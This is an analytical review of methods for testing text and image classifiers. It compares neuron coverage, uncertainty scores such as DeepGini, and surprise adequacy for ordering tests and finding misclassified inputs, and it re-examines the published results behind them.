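In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList because accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well a model handles new text. Testers list the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation, and write templates that produce many tests of each. For example, a sentiment classifier should give more weight to a writer's current opinion than to an earlier one. A tester can check this with "I used to hate this airline, but now I like it" and hundreds of variants with other verbs and nouns. The template sets the correct label for all of them, here "positive".

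*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types of CheckList test. The airline sentence is a minimum functionality test, a simple example with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing "airline" with "hotel". A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a certain direction, such as adding "I hated the food".

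In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The test sentences are artificial, so a failure on one is not quite the same as a misclassified customer review. But unlike adversarial examples, they aren't found by searching for inputs that fool one particular model.

### Discarding tests that add no coverage

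Templates also produce many near-copies. Sekhon and colleagues give the examples "I liked the cabin crew", "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft". They designed Mask Neuron Coverage to discard such repeats.

Sekhon and colleagues use bins like those of KMNC, both for each neuron at each word position and for each attention weight. Before any masking, coverage is

$$\frac{W + \lambda A}{W_{\text{all}} + \lambda A_{\text{all}}}$$

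where $W$ and $A$ are the numbers of word bins and attention bins that the suite reaches, $W_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the totals, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attention bins count.

They then learn which words and word pairs matter by inserting an extra layer just after the embeddings and training only that layer. The layer learns two masks of 1s and 0s, one covering every word in the vocabulary and the other every pair of words. The training favours masks that preserve the model's predictions while keeping few word pairs. With the masks in place, BERT made the same prediction as before for 99.3% of the film-review sentences, and RoBERTa for 97.4%. A bin then counts as covered only if an important word or pair reaches it.

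Finally, a filter discards each test that adds no coverage to the tests before it. A stricter version discards every test that adds less than a set amount. In the example above, the filter keeps the cabin crew sentence and discards the other two because they activate the same attention neurons as it does. It also keeps "The customer service was exceptional", which activates different ones.

### The best threshold and the average one

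Sekhon and colleagues tested the filter on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used 23 kinds of test, with 1,500 tests of each kind. They also ran nine kinds of test, with only 200 of each, on a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The questions came from QQP, a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, but the model had been trained on a different collection of paraphrases.

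The filter removed about 63% of the sentiment tests, ranging from about 10% of tests with typos to almost 90% of tests that mention a religion. Sekhon and colleagues also report in the paper's introduction that failure detection improved by 13% on average. That figure comes from the table, which gives the change in the failure rate, in percentage points, after filtering with and without the masks. They tried ten thresholds for each kind of test and report both the best result and the average.

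| Model and tests | Tests removed | With masks, best | With masks, average | No masks, best | No masks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 63.6% | +13.78 | +1.55 | +13.51 | +1.10 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 63.0% | +7.29 | −1.85 | +6.68 | −1.77 |
| BERT, question pairs | 88.9% | +6.15 | −0.33 | +5.96 | −0.96 |

(The paper prints −1.10 for RoBERTa without masks, but its results for the 23 kinds of test average −1.77.)

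On average, a random subset has the same failure rate as the full suite. If 150 of 1,500 tests fail, 500 tests drawn at random will contain about 50 failures, which is still 10%. Random selection can therefore shrink a suite by 63% without lowering its expected failure rate, so a coverage filter has to raise the rate to improve on random selection. Averaged over the thresholds, the filter raised the rate slightly on BERT and lowered it on RoBERTa.

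Taking the best of ten thresholds would produce a gain even if coverage had nothing to do with failures. If a tester draws ten random subsets of 50 tests from a suite in which 10% fail, the one with the most failures will have a failure rate of about 17% on average. The tester also couldn't choose the best threshold without already knowing which tests fail.

Two kinds of test supply 59% of the total gain on BERT at the best thresholds. One of them changes people's names. Of all the tests of this kind, 5.1% failed, compared with 100% at the best threshold. The average over the ten thresholds was 16.9%, so the other nine must have averaged only 7.6%. The best threshold probably left very few tests. In a related experiment with RoBERTa, the strictest of five thresholds discarded about 97% of the tests. (The main text of the paper gives 2.83%, but a caption gives 97.17%, which fits better because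 stricter thresholds discard more.)

The largest average gain on BERT came from the "used to, but now" tests, like the sentence about the airline. The failure rate rose from 29.9% to 46.8%, which a single favorable threshold can't explain. On RoBERTa, however, the failure rate for the same kind of test fell from 52.7% to 45.6%. Without masks, the published figures for this test are identical for the two models, 53.30% at best and 46.27% on average. One pair may be a copying error, which is a reason to doubt the BERT result.

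Across all the sentiment tests, the average failure rate on BERT rose for 13 kinds and fell for 10. On RoBERTa, it rose for 7 and fell for 16. The masks, the method's main innovation, changed the averages by less than one point.

Filtering also discards failures. BERT failed about 30% of the sentiment tests, or roughly 450 out of 1,500. If the filter keeps 36.4% of the tests and raises the failure rate by 1.55 points, about 175 failures remain. That may be acceptable if the lost failures repeat the ones that remain, but the failure rate doesn't show whether they do. In one question-pair test, which changes a place name in both questions, 5% of the original suite failed, and the filter removed every failure at all ten thresholds.

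### Other uses of the same coverage

Sekhon and colleagues also used their coverage measure to choose new training data. A program transformed existing texts, for instance by swapping in synonyms, and kept the new versions that raised coverage. The researchers added these to the training set and retrained the model.

| Training data | Accuracy, SST-2 | Accuracy, question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.22% | 90.91% |
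| With randomly chosen additions | 90.45% | 90.96% |
| With additions chosen by coverage | 90.41% | 91.03% |

The number of random and coverage-guided additions was the same, 6,541 for SST-2 and 14,005 for question pairs. The coverage-guided additions did slightly worse than the random ones on one dataset and slightly better on the other. The additions may have helped a little, but guiding them by coverage made no visible difference.

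Another experiment used Dynabench, a benchmark for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote its examples with a model in the loop, over three rounds of increasing difficulty. For a large RoBERTa model, coverage was 0.175, 0.179 and 0.181 on the three test sets, and 0.185 on all three combined. Coverage rose with difficulty, but there are only three values, and longer or more varied texts could also explain the small increase. Sekhon and colleagues don't report how many errors the model made on each set, so we can't compare coverage with failures.

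They also showed that filtered suites reach a given level of coverage with fewer tests. The filter is designed to do this, and the result doesn't indicate whether those tests fail.

### Ordering film reviews

All these tests come from templates or deliberate transformations, except the Dynabench examples. Few studies have measured coverage against errors on natural text. Chen and colleagues correlated coverage with natural failures over hundreds of equal-sized test suites, but mostly for image models, and nobody seems to have done the same for a text classifier.

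The closest measurement comes from Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They trained 100 versions of a transformer to classify film reviews from the website IMDB, and ordered the test reviews by coverage. They then checked how early the misclassified reviews appeared, using the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). Despite its name, APFD here counts every misclassified review as a separate fault. For $n$ reviews, of which $m$ fail at positions $T_1, \dots, T_m$ in the order,

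$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{T_1 + \dots + T_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

If the model misclassifies two of ten reviews and those two come first and fourth in the test order, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.8. If the tester reverses the order, they come seventh and tenth, and the APFD is 0.2. A random order scores about 0.5. In a long list, a score of 0.6 means the misclassified reviews are on average 40% of the way down.

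Weiss and Tonella also made a harder test set by adding corrupted reviews to the originals. The corruptions imitate everyday mistakes such as typos, unsuitable synonyms and wrong autocorrections. They do not depend on the model, so they avoid a problem with attacks, which choose each change by its effect on the prediction. The table gives the APFD for both sets.

| Criterion | Original reviews | With corrupted reviews |
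|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 26.53% | 30.82% |
| NBC | 60.09% | 54.02% |
| SNAC | 51.32% | 50.01% |
| TKNC, most active neuron | 51.43% | 50.04% |
| KMNC, 2 bins | 51.41% | 50.05% |

SNAC, TKNC and KMNC did no better than a random order would. Their scores are so similar that many reviews probably tied and were ranked by their order in the dataset. The definitions also suggest many ties. When TKNC counts only the most active neuron in each layer, every review covers exactly one neuron per layer. With KMNC, a review whose activations stay within the training range covers exactly one bin per neuron, however many bins there are. Under SNAC, a review whose activations never exceed the training maximum covers nothing. These criteria therefore provide little information about a single review, but this does not show that activations are unrelated to errors.

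A tester can avoid some ties by always choosing the review that adds the most new coverage to those already chosen. Weiss and Tonella also tried this, and it hardly changed the results for reviews, with NC scoring 26.55% and NBC 60.08%. Presumably a few reviews covered everything the suite could cover. KMNC might do better with many more bins, but the computation did not finish in a reasonable time at 1,000 and 10,000 bins, the values in the original DeepGini study.

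NBC gives the best result for coverage. Its advantage of almost nine points over SNAC must come from unusually low activations, which SNAC does not count. But in the same study NBC scored only 39% to 43% on the original clothing images and about 49% on colour photographs, so a tester has no assurance that it will work on the next model.

On average, NC put the misclassified reviews almost three quarters of the way down the list. Reading the same list from the bottom would give an APFD of about 73.5% for the original reviews and 69.2% for the corrupted ones, practically the same as for DeepGini, a measure of the model's uncertainty. This is probably because more neurons exceed the threshold when the model is confident, and confident predictions are more often right. NC also scored below 50% on all three image collections in the study. So the number of active neurons can help a tester find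 errors, but putting high coverage first is the wrong order.

### Hidden states as a warning sign

Some researchers use a recurrent network's hidden states to predict which inputs will fail. In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) group similar hidden states into clusters and treat each cluster as one state of a simpler machine. The clusters follow where hidden states occur, unlike the cells of Du and colleagues' grid. Golshanrad and Faghih then use six coverage criteria, one of which counts the states in which a test suite's inputs end.

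Golshanrad and Faghih write that they have "statistically proven" a relationship between their coverage and the model's error rate. They tested whether accuracy in the areas that a suite covers differs from accuracy overall, and found a significant difference. This suggests that a network makes more mistakes in some areas of its state space than in others. But a suite with higher coverage doesn't necessarily contain more mistakes, because the network may be reliable in the additional areas. The experiments also used handwritten digits and eight spoken commands rather than text.

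They got a more practical result by training a second model on features of the states and a record of the network's errors. This model predicts how likely the network is to be wrong on a new input, with an AUROC above 80%. But like Zhou and colleagues' attack detector, it does not measure coverage, so its success is not evidence for coverage.

DeepState, a selection method from 2022, also works on individual inputs. It selects inputs that a recurrent network has probably misclassified, based on how the network's state changes while processing each one. Its developers report that, on image and text tasks, it found misclassified inputs more effectively than selection by coverage. This fits the film-review results, where the useful information came from how the model responded to each review, not from which new units the review covered.

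### False answers to ordinary questions

A chatbot can also fail on an ordinary question by giving a false answer. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed nine coverage criteria for such models and used them to rank questions from three collections, including TruthfulQA. Four criteria concern the outputs of the attention mechanism and three count active neurons. The other two divide the range of the model's uncertainty into bins and count how many an answer reaches. The researchers tested two versions of Llama-2 and one of Vicuna, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was true.

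In a preliminary experiment, coverage on all nine criteria rose with the variety of the questions. Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 tests from 100 questions that belonged to one, two, three or all of the dataset's categories. On the smaller Llama-2, coverage on one attention criterion rose from 0.09 with one category to 0.19 with all. The suites were equally large, so this is good evidence that the criteria respond to a wider range of subjects. Xie and colleagues did not count false answers in this experiment.

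Xie and colleagues report better ranking results than with a random order, DeepGini or two other scores based on the model's output probabilities. But they measured success by mean absolute error and mean squared error, neither of which directly measures how many wrong answers a tester would find in, for example, the first 100 checked. Two of the nine criteria are also measures of uncertainty, so better results from those two would be weak evidence that covering neurons is useful.

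Answer length could be another explanation. The criteria count the bins or neurons reached at any word of the answer, so longer answers tend to score higher. They also have more chances to include a false statement. An easy comparison would be to rank the questions by the length of the model's answers. Coverage would have to outperform that ranking before anyone could attribute the result to neuron activity.

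## Do simple uncertainty scores find failures sooner than coverage?

Simple uncertainty scores find failures sooner than coverage in the studies of text classifiers that compare the two directly. Weiss and Tonella ordered film reviews by the uncertainty of the model's predictions and got an APFD of 73.5%, compared with 60.1% for the best coverage criterion. For news articles, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, report corresponding figures of 85.1% and 76.9%. Uncertainty scores also need much less computation, because they use only the probabilities the model already produces. Their main weakness is that they put confident wrong answers near the end of the list.

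### Four scores from the same probabilities

Suppose a model sorts texts into three topics. It gives one text the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another text 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Four common scores give different rankings of which text a tester should label first.

| Score | Formula | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | largest $p_i$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
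| Margin | largest $p_i$ minus second largest | 0.2 | 0 | second text |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 1.03 | 0.69 | first text |
| DeepGini | $1-\sum_i p_i^2$ | 0.62 | 0.50 | first text |

A low maximum probability, a small margin, high entropy or a high DeepGini value means that the model is unsure. The DeepGini value for the first text is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. Feng, Shi and colleagues proposed this score in *DeepGini* and explain it as the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities will differ. DeepGini and entropy rise when the probability spreads over more topics, but the margin ignores the third topic.

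If we take the probabilities at face value, the tie under maximum probability is right, because both predictions have a 50% chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues justify DeepGini partly by proving that it peaks only when all classes are equally likely. But Weiss and Tonella point out that one minus the maximum probability, the simplest score, has the same property.

With two classes, as in sentiment analysis, the disagreement disappears. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class, which is at least 0.5. The margin is then $2p-1$ and DeepGini is

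$$1-p^2-(1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises steadily, while DeepGini and entropy fall steadily. For example, a review with $p=0.6$ has a margin of 0.2 and a DeepGini of 0.48, and a review with $p=0.9$ has a margin of 0.8 and a DeepGini of 0.18. All four scores rank the first review ahead of the second, and they agree on the order of any other pair. On a sentiment classifier, comparing any of these scores with coverage therefore gives the same result.

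### Ordering tests by coverage

If two of ten tests fail, an order that puts them first and third has an APFD of 0.85, and one that puts them fourth and ninth has 0.40. The best possible APFD is below 1 because two failures can't both come first. With $m$ failures among $n$ tests, it is $1-m/2n$, here 0.9.

Tests can be ordered by total coverage or by additional coverage. Total coverage ranks each test by how many units it covers alone. Additional coverage starts with the test that covers the most units, then repeatedly picks the one that covers the most units not yet covered. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with four tests of a conventional program that has eight statements. Test A covers statements 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. Test B covers five of those six, C covers 1 to 4, and D covers 5 to 8. Total coverage puts B second, but additional coverage puts it last because C and D each add a new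 statement and B adds none.

Ordering tests by additional coverage favours variety, but on neural networks coverage quickly reaches its maximum. Feng and colleagues ordered 10,000 images of handwritten digits for the network LeNet-5. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage (NC) reached its maximum of 84% after 22 images, and one version of NBC reached its maximum after five. The remaining images could add no coverage, so the method ordered more than 99% of the list by total coverage instead.

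Total coverage often does little to rank the images at that point, because all of them tie under TKNC and nearly all tie under KMNC. The exception to early saturation is KMNC with 1,000 bins, which needed 8,814 images to reach its maximum. But the program has to update the coverage of all remaining tests after each choice, so its running time grows with the square of the number of tests. Ordering the images this way took about nine and a half hours.

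### The original comparison on digits

DeepGini ordered the same 10,000 images in 0.45 seconds. Feng and colleagues adjusted APFD so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On this scale, DeepGini scored 0.984, compared with 0.638 for NBC, 0.599 for KMNC, 0.385 for NC at a threshold of 0.75, and 0.023 for TKNC.

TKNC reached its maximum after at most 86 images and the rest tied, so putting those in random order would have given a score of about 0.5. Instead, the failures came almost last, so something other than coverage determined the order, and the score can't measure what coverage contributes. Ties probably also explain why three versions of NBC and three of SNAC all scored 0.638 or 0.639. Uncertainty was clearly much better on these images, but the exact size of its lead depends partly on how the software handled ties.

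Feng and colleagues then added almost 40,000 adversarial images. DeepGini rose to 0.991, while no criterion that counts neurons scored above 0.40. Weiss and Tonella consider this test unfair to coverage. Many attacks make the smallest change that flips the prediction, so the wrong class ends up only slightly ahead of the right one. The attack itself therefore makes the model look unsure, and DeepGini measures uncertainty from the same output that the attack manipulates. The model may not look as unsure when it misclassifies an ordinary image.

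### Surprise as a third contender

The surprise coverage that Chen and colleagues tested is based on a score called surprise adequacy. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed the score in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018). They wanted test inputs to be surprising compared with the training data, but not excessively so. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) used the idea to order tests, on the grounds that a model may not be well prepared for a surprising input.

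The likelihood-based version, LSA, is the score from which Chen and colleagues computed LSC. The distance-based version, DSA, is

$$\text{DSA} = \frac{a}{b}$$

where $a$ is the distance from the new input's activations to those of the nearest training input in the predicted class, and $b$ is the distance from that training input to the nearest one in any other class. If a review classified as positive is at distance 2 from the nearest positive training review, and that review is at distance 4 from the nearest negative one, its DSA is 0.5. At distances of 3 and 2 it would be 1.5, which makes the prediction more suspect. A faster version, MDSA, measures how far an input is from the average activations, taking into account how widely they normally vary.

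DSA is slow to compute because it compares every test with the training inputs. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents software that computes the same values in as little as 3% of the original time.

Turning surprise into coverage is a poor way to order tests. Each test falls into a single bin, so all tests cover the same amount on their own, and once every reachable bin contains a test, further tests add no coverage. Weiss and Tonella found that running the most surprising inputs first often works better.

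### Film reviews

Weiss and Tonella tested film reviews as part of a larger comparison that also covered three image collections. They tried 39 methods, 24 of which used neuron coverage, and made their harder test sets from corrupted inputs instead of adversarial examples. The table shows the APFD for the reviews.

| Method | Original reviews | With corrupted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, margin, entropy, DeepGini | 73.52% | 68.93% |
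| DSA | 66.20% | 65.18% |
| MDSA | 65.78% | 64.14% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60.38% | 56.56% |
| NBC, the best coverage criterion | 60.09% | 54.02% |
| LSA | 55.83% | 56.14% |

The four simple scores have identical results because the reviews have only two classes. In this table, LSA and MDSA compare each review only with training reviews of the class the model predicts for it.

The models classified about 84% of the original reviews correctly, so a perfect order would score about 92%. Uncertainty achieved 56% of the possible improvement over a random order, DSA 39% and NBC 24%. With the corrupted reviews added, accuracy was about 80%, and uncertainty still led with 47%, while DSA barely changed at 38% and NBC fell to 10%.

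Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, runs the model many times (here 200) with different neurons switched off at random and measures how often the predictions disagree. Its result on reviews is surprising because it has a better theoretical foundation than the simple scores and performed well on images. One possible explanation is that many reviews got the same prediction in all 200 runs. Their scores would then be tied, whereas the probabilities from a single run would still have separated them.

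The simple scores beat the surprise and coverage methods with very low p-values, even after correcting for 741 pairwise comparisons. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini, maximum probability and entropy. The advantage therefore comes from using the output probabilities, and DeepGini's particular formula adds no measurable benefit.

### Images and running time

The results on images support the same conclusion. For each row, the coverage column below gives the paper's best result from any coverage criterion, though a tester couldn't know in advance which criterion would do best.

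| Images | DeepGini | DSA | Best coverage result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 98.22% | 92.48% | 56.89% |
| Digits, with corrupted | 87.80% | 69.73% | 70.36% |
| Clothing, original | 86.35% | 76.71% | 50.48% |
| Clothing, with corrupted | 72.36% | 71.48% | 59.63% |
| Photographs, original | 70.89% | 61.17% | 50.36% |
| Photographs, with corrupted | 68.90% | 57.93% | 50.80% |

Coverage did best on the digits with corrupted images, where SNAC scored slightly higher than DSA. Corruption may push activations above the training range, as the patches on road images probably did in Chen and colleagues' study. DeepGini still scored 17 points higher than SNAC.

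Only the times for digits are comparable, because Weiss and Tonella ran several of the other experiments at once. Ordering a set of digits took one or two seconds with the simple scores, 11 to 53 seconds with neuron coverage, one minute with MDSA and almost 18 minutes with DSA. For most testers, even 18 minutes is negligible compared with the time it takes to label thousands of inputs. Speed matters much only with criteria such as KMNC with 1,000 bins, which can take hours on a small network and become impractical on a large one.

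A tester might also want to retrain the model on the selected inputs. In *DeepGini*, models retrained on the first 10% of the adversarial images reached an average accuracy of 96%, compared with 83% to 85% for images selected by coverage or surprise coverage. The gains on film reviews were far smaller. Weiss and Tonella retrained their models on a fifth of one part of the test reviews and measured accuracy on the rest. Retraining on randomly selected reviews raised accuracy from 83.72% to 83.95%. Selecting with DeepGini added another 0.17 percentage points and with DSA 0.24, while NC did 0.26 points worse than random selection. Uncertainty scores find more misclassified reviews, but on this evidence labelling those reviews and retraining on them hardly improves the model.

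### News articles and encyclopedia entries

Li and colleagues tested coverage, surprise and uncertainty on two BERT models in 2026. One sorts news articles into four topics with 93% accuracy. The other sorts texts from DBPedia, a collection based on Wikipedia, into 14 categories with 99% accuracy. The researchers used the original texts, corrupted texts, and an even mix of original and adversarial texts. The table gives the APFD in percent.

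| Method | News, original | News, corrupted | News, adversarial | DBPedia, original | DBPedia, corrupted | DBPedia, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| KMNC, additional | 76.9 | 67.4 | 62.5 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| KMNC, total | 49.5 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
| NC, total | 52.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
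| NC, additional | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| MDSA, as coverage | 61.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

KMNC with additional coverage has the best result of any coverage criterion on natural text so far. Weiss and Tonella had to limit KMNC to two bins per neuron. With finer bins, it may put unusual texts first because they reach bins that few other texts reach, which would make it work rather like surprise. It took 67 minutes to order 7,600 articles, while DeepGini took 0.01 seconds once the model had produced its probabilities. It scored only about 40% on the original clothing images and photographs, so a tester can't rely on it to work well on another model.

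Reversing NC's order would not reliably match DeepGini. It would have done so for film reviews, where NC scored far below 50%. But on the original DBPedia texts, the reversed order would score 71.9%, almost 19 points below DeepGini, and on the original news articles it would score 47.7%, worse than a random order.

The surprise scores look weaker in this study than in the film-review experiment. One reason may be that Li and colleagues converted the scores into coverage before ordering the texts, instead of ranking by surprise directly. Their results are therefore weak evidence against surprise itself.

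### Models that read code

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared uncertainty with surprise on 17 language models that classify program code. They did not test neuron coverage. The models detect copied functionality (clones), security vulnerabilities or technical debt (shortcuts that will make the code harder to maintain). Both scores guided the same selection method, DeepEST, which draws tests one by one, some of them at random. The table shows how many failures a tester would typically find in 200 tests.

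| Task | Random | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 41 | 71 | 88 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 103 | 119 |
| Vulnerabilities | about 77 | 95 | 75 |

(The random figure for vulnerabilities follows from the models' average accuracy of 62%.)

DSA did better here than on film reviews, finding more failures than DeepGini in two of the three tasks. But its results varied much more between models and runs. For clones, the middle half of the results spanned 76 failures for DSA and 23 for DeepGini, and there were only three clone models. In the vulnerability task, DSA did no better than random selection.

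Most of the 13 selection methods choose tests partly at random, favouring those with higher scores, and none just takes the 200 highest-scoring tests. The size of a score therefore matters as well as its rank, which is why margin and DeepGini can select different tests even when the model has only two classes. The study thus supports using uncertainty or surprise to choose tests, but it doesn't show which gives the better ranking.

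### Errors the model is sure about

A sentiment classifier might give "The best film of the year, if you enjoy watching paint dry" a 98% probability of being positive. All four scores would put this review near the end of the list, where a tester with a limited budget won't see it. Feng and colleagues accept that a model can give a wrong class a clearly higher probability than the right one, and that DeepGini won't detect all misclassified inputs. On average, the misclassified film reviews were 26% of the way down the uncertainty list, compared with about 8% in a perfect order.

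Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Some inputs lie near the boundary between classes, where uncertainty is high. Others are unlike anything in the training data but far from the boundary, so the model can be both confident and wrong. The researchers' remedy combines a score for each kind:

$$s = 0.8\,A + 0.2\,B$$

The researchers compute $A$ and $B$ by comparing a text's activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of training texts. $A$ is high if, judging by the nearby training texts, another class is almost as likely as the predicted one. $B$ is high if few training texts of the predicted class are nearby. They scale both to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

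On news articles, the combined score raised the APFD from 85.1% to 86.3% for original texts and from 73.2% to 74.8% for corrupted ones. On DBPedia, it rose from 90.7% to 95.6% for original texts and by about one point for corrupted ones. So the combined score moves up some of the failures that DeepGini ranks too low, but it needs the training data and access to the network's internals, and ordering the DBPedia texts took 19 minutes.

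Coverage could also help if it selected confident errors early. Its lower APFD doesn't rule this out, because a method can find fewer failures overall and still find different ones. Labeling some texts at random is a simpler safeguard, because it gives a confident error the same chance of selection as any other text.

### Calibration and changed data

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so 90% of its predictions with a probability of 0.9 should be correct. Weiss and Tonella note that output probabilities usually understate the risk of an error. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants, for example, to label every text with an error risk above 5%.

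Inaccurate probabilities matter less for ordering texts. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the texts where its confidence is 99%, and on 30% of those where its confidence is 80%. The probabilities are badly off, but starting with the less certain texts still finds failures sooner. Methods that try to correct the probabilities have brought little benefit for ordering. Li and colleagues tested two, FAST and NNS, and on both text collections their APFD was within 0.7 points of DeepGini's.

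Changes in the data are a bigger problem. DeepGini's APFD fell by about 12 points on corrupted news articles and 10 on corrupted DBPedia texts. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, since the best possible APFD falls when a model makes more mistakes. Coverage also did worse, with KMNC losing more than nine points on the news articles, and uncertainty still beat coverage in every comparison on corrupted text.

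On images, ordering tests by uncertainty can be little better than ordering them at random. With corrupted pictures of clothing, Li and colleagues measured an APFD of 54.8% for DeepGini, down from 83.7%. With adversarial pictures of house numbers, DeepGini scored 50.3%, no better than a random order, while NC scored 69.4%. The second result contradicts the adversarial results in *DeepGini*, but the choice of attack may explain the difference. Some attacks keep pushing the model towards the wrong answer after the prediction flips, which produces confident errors. The adversarial texts did not have this effect, since DeepGini led NC by at least 25 points on both text collections. The evidence therefore gives testers some reason to measure coverage as well if they expect attacks on images, but not if they expect attacks on text.

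### Free-form answers

All four scores need a fixed list of classes. *TopoMap* (2025) lists Monte Carlo dropout as an alternative for models that predict a number, because the tester can compare the values from repeated runs. Free-form text is harder to score because a chatbot may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", which makes it look unsure even though both answers mean the same thing. Neither Li and colleagues nor Asgari and colleagues included generated output in their experiments.

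One solution is to measure whether several answers agree in meaning. For generated code, *Code-MUE* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty by running the programs it writes on the same inputs and comparing their behavior, so differently worded programs count as agreeing if they behave alike. The evaluation covered eight language models and four benchmarks, with tasks such as completing, repairing and translating code. The method depends on good inputs. If two sorting programs differ only on empty lists, they will seem to agree unless one of the inputs is an empty list, and the model will look more certain than it should. The method also can't detect an error that the model repeats in every answer.

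Coverage doesn't need classes because it is computed directly from neuron activations. So far this has been a small advantage. In the study by Wei and colleagues, neuron coverage ranked successful attacks on chatbots only slightly better than chance.

### When to stop

A tester can't tell from an ordered list when to stop labelling. Even if the model got the last 50 texts right, there may still be confident errors further down. Coverage is meant to provide a stopping point, but NC reached its maximum after 22 of Feng and colleagues' 10,000 images, which is too few to justify stopping.

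A better basis for stopping is an estimate of the model's accuracy. If a tester labels $n$ random texts and the true accuracy is $q$, the typical error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 200 texts and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. The tester can keep adding texts until the estimate is precise enough for the decision.

Tests chosen to find failures are unsuitable for estimating a model's overall failure rate because they contain too many failures. Statistical weights can correct for the selection, but the corrected estimates may vary widely. With 200 tests, Asgari and colleagues found typical errors of 2.5 to 3.4 points for random samples and 6 to 17 points for RHC-Sampling, one of the best methods for finding failures.

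Uncertainty and surprise scores can still improve the accuracy estimate if the tester uses them to form groups. The KCenterHT method divides the texts into groups with similar scores, draws random texts from each group and weights the results by group size. Its typical error was between 1.9 and 3.3 points. A tester with 400 labels could use 200 to estimate accuracy from a sample drawn this way and the other 200 for the texts with the highest uncertainty.

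## Do coverage-guided suites expose different failures or only more of them?

Coverage-guided suites sometimes contain more failures than unguided ones, but there is little evidence from text models that the extra failures are of a different kind. In the closest comparison, targeting coverage produced 59 more adversarial film reviews, but from only nine more original reviews. Most experiments count failures without checking how many share a cause, so they can't show whether coverage guidance exposes different ones.

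### Thirty failures or eight faults

Suppose two methods each choose 200 texts for labelling. Method A finds 30 failures and method B finds 12. Someone then sorts the failures into clusters of similar cases, each standing for one presumed fault. Two of the clusters contain failures from both methods.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 12 |
| Faults | 3 | 8 |
| Faults per 100 labelled texts | 1.5 | 4 |
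| Faults that only this method found | 1 | 6 |

Method A finds more failures but fewer faults than method B, so a developer who wants to know what is wrong with the model learns more from B. But if A's three faults cause most of the errors users encounter, fixing those three would help users more, so the frequency of each fault is also worth recording.

The overlap between the two sets of faults is the number in both divided by the number in either:

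$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

Here it is 2/9, or 22%. The same formula works for individual failures if both methods choose from a fixed collection of texts. It doesn't work for generated texts, because two programs hardly ever produce the same sentence, so researchers have to compare the clusters instead, or the original texts that the programs altered.

Low overlap is weak evidence by itself. Two random samples of 200 from a collection of 10,000 texts share only four texts on average, so most of their failures differ too. Coverage might find failures that uncertainty misses simply because it chooses texts almost at random. Coverage contributes something only if it adds more new faults to those found by uncertainty than a random sample of the same size would.

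### Estimating faults by clustering

Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults by clustering misclassified images, then correlated the counts with coverage. They first collected every training and test image that the tested network misclassified. They used VGG-16, a network trained on a large collection of photographs, to convert each image into 512 numbers, and added the true label and the tested network's wrong prediction. They then used two programs to form the clusters. UMAP condensed the 514 numbers while keeping similar images close together, and HDBSCAN grouped the images into dense clusters and set isolated ones aside as noise. A test suite's number of faults is the number of clusters from which it contains at least one image.

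The number of clusters ranged from 85 for a digit classifier to 187 for a photograph classifier. The digit classifier had misclassified 9,270 images, or about 109 per cluster, and the photograph classifier 2,880, or about 15 per cluster. The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. The researchers tried several configurations, chose the one with the most compact and best separated clusters, and inspected the features of each cluster for common patterns.

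The researchers found that the diversity of the images correlated with the number of faults, which they counted as clusters, but in preliminary experiments it did not correlate with the rate of failures, meaning wrong predictions.

They also checked whether the failures in each cluster share a cause. If so, training the network on some of the cluster's images should correct its errors on the others. For each of the ten largest clusters in two networks, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times with different random splits.

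| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

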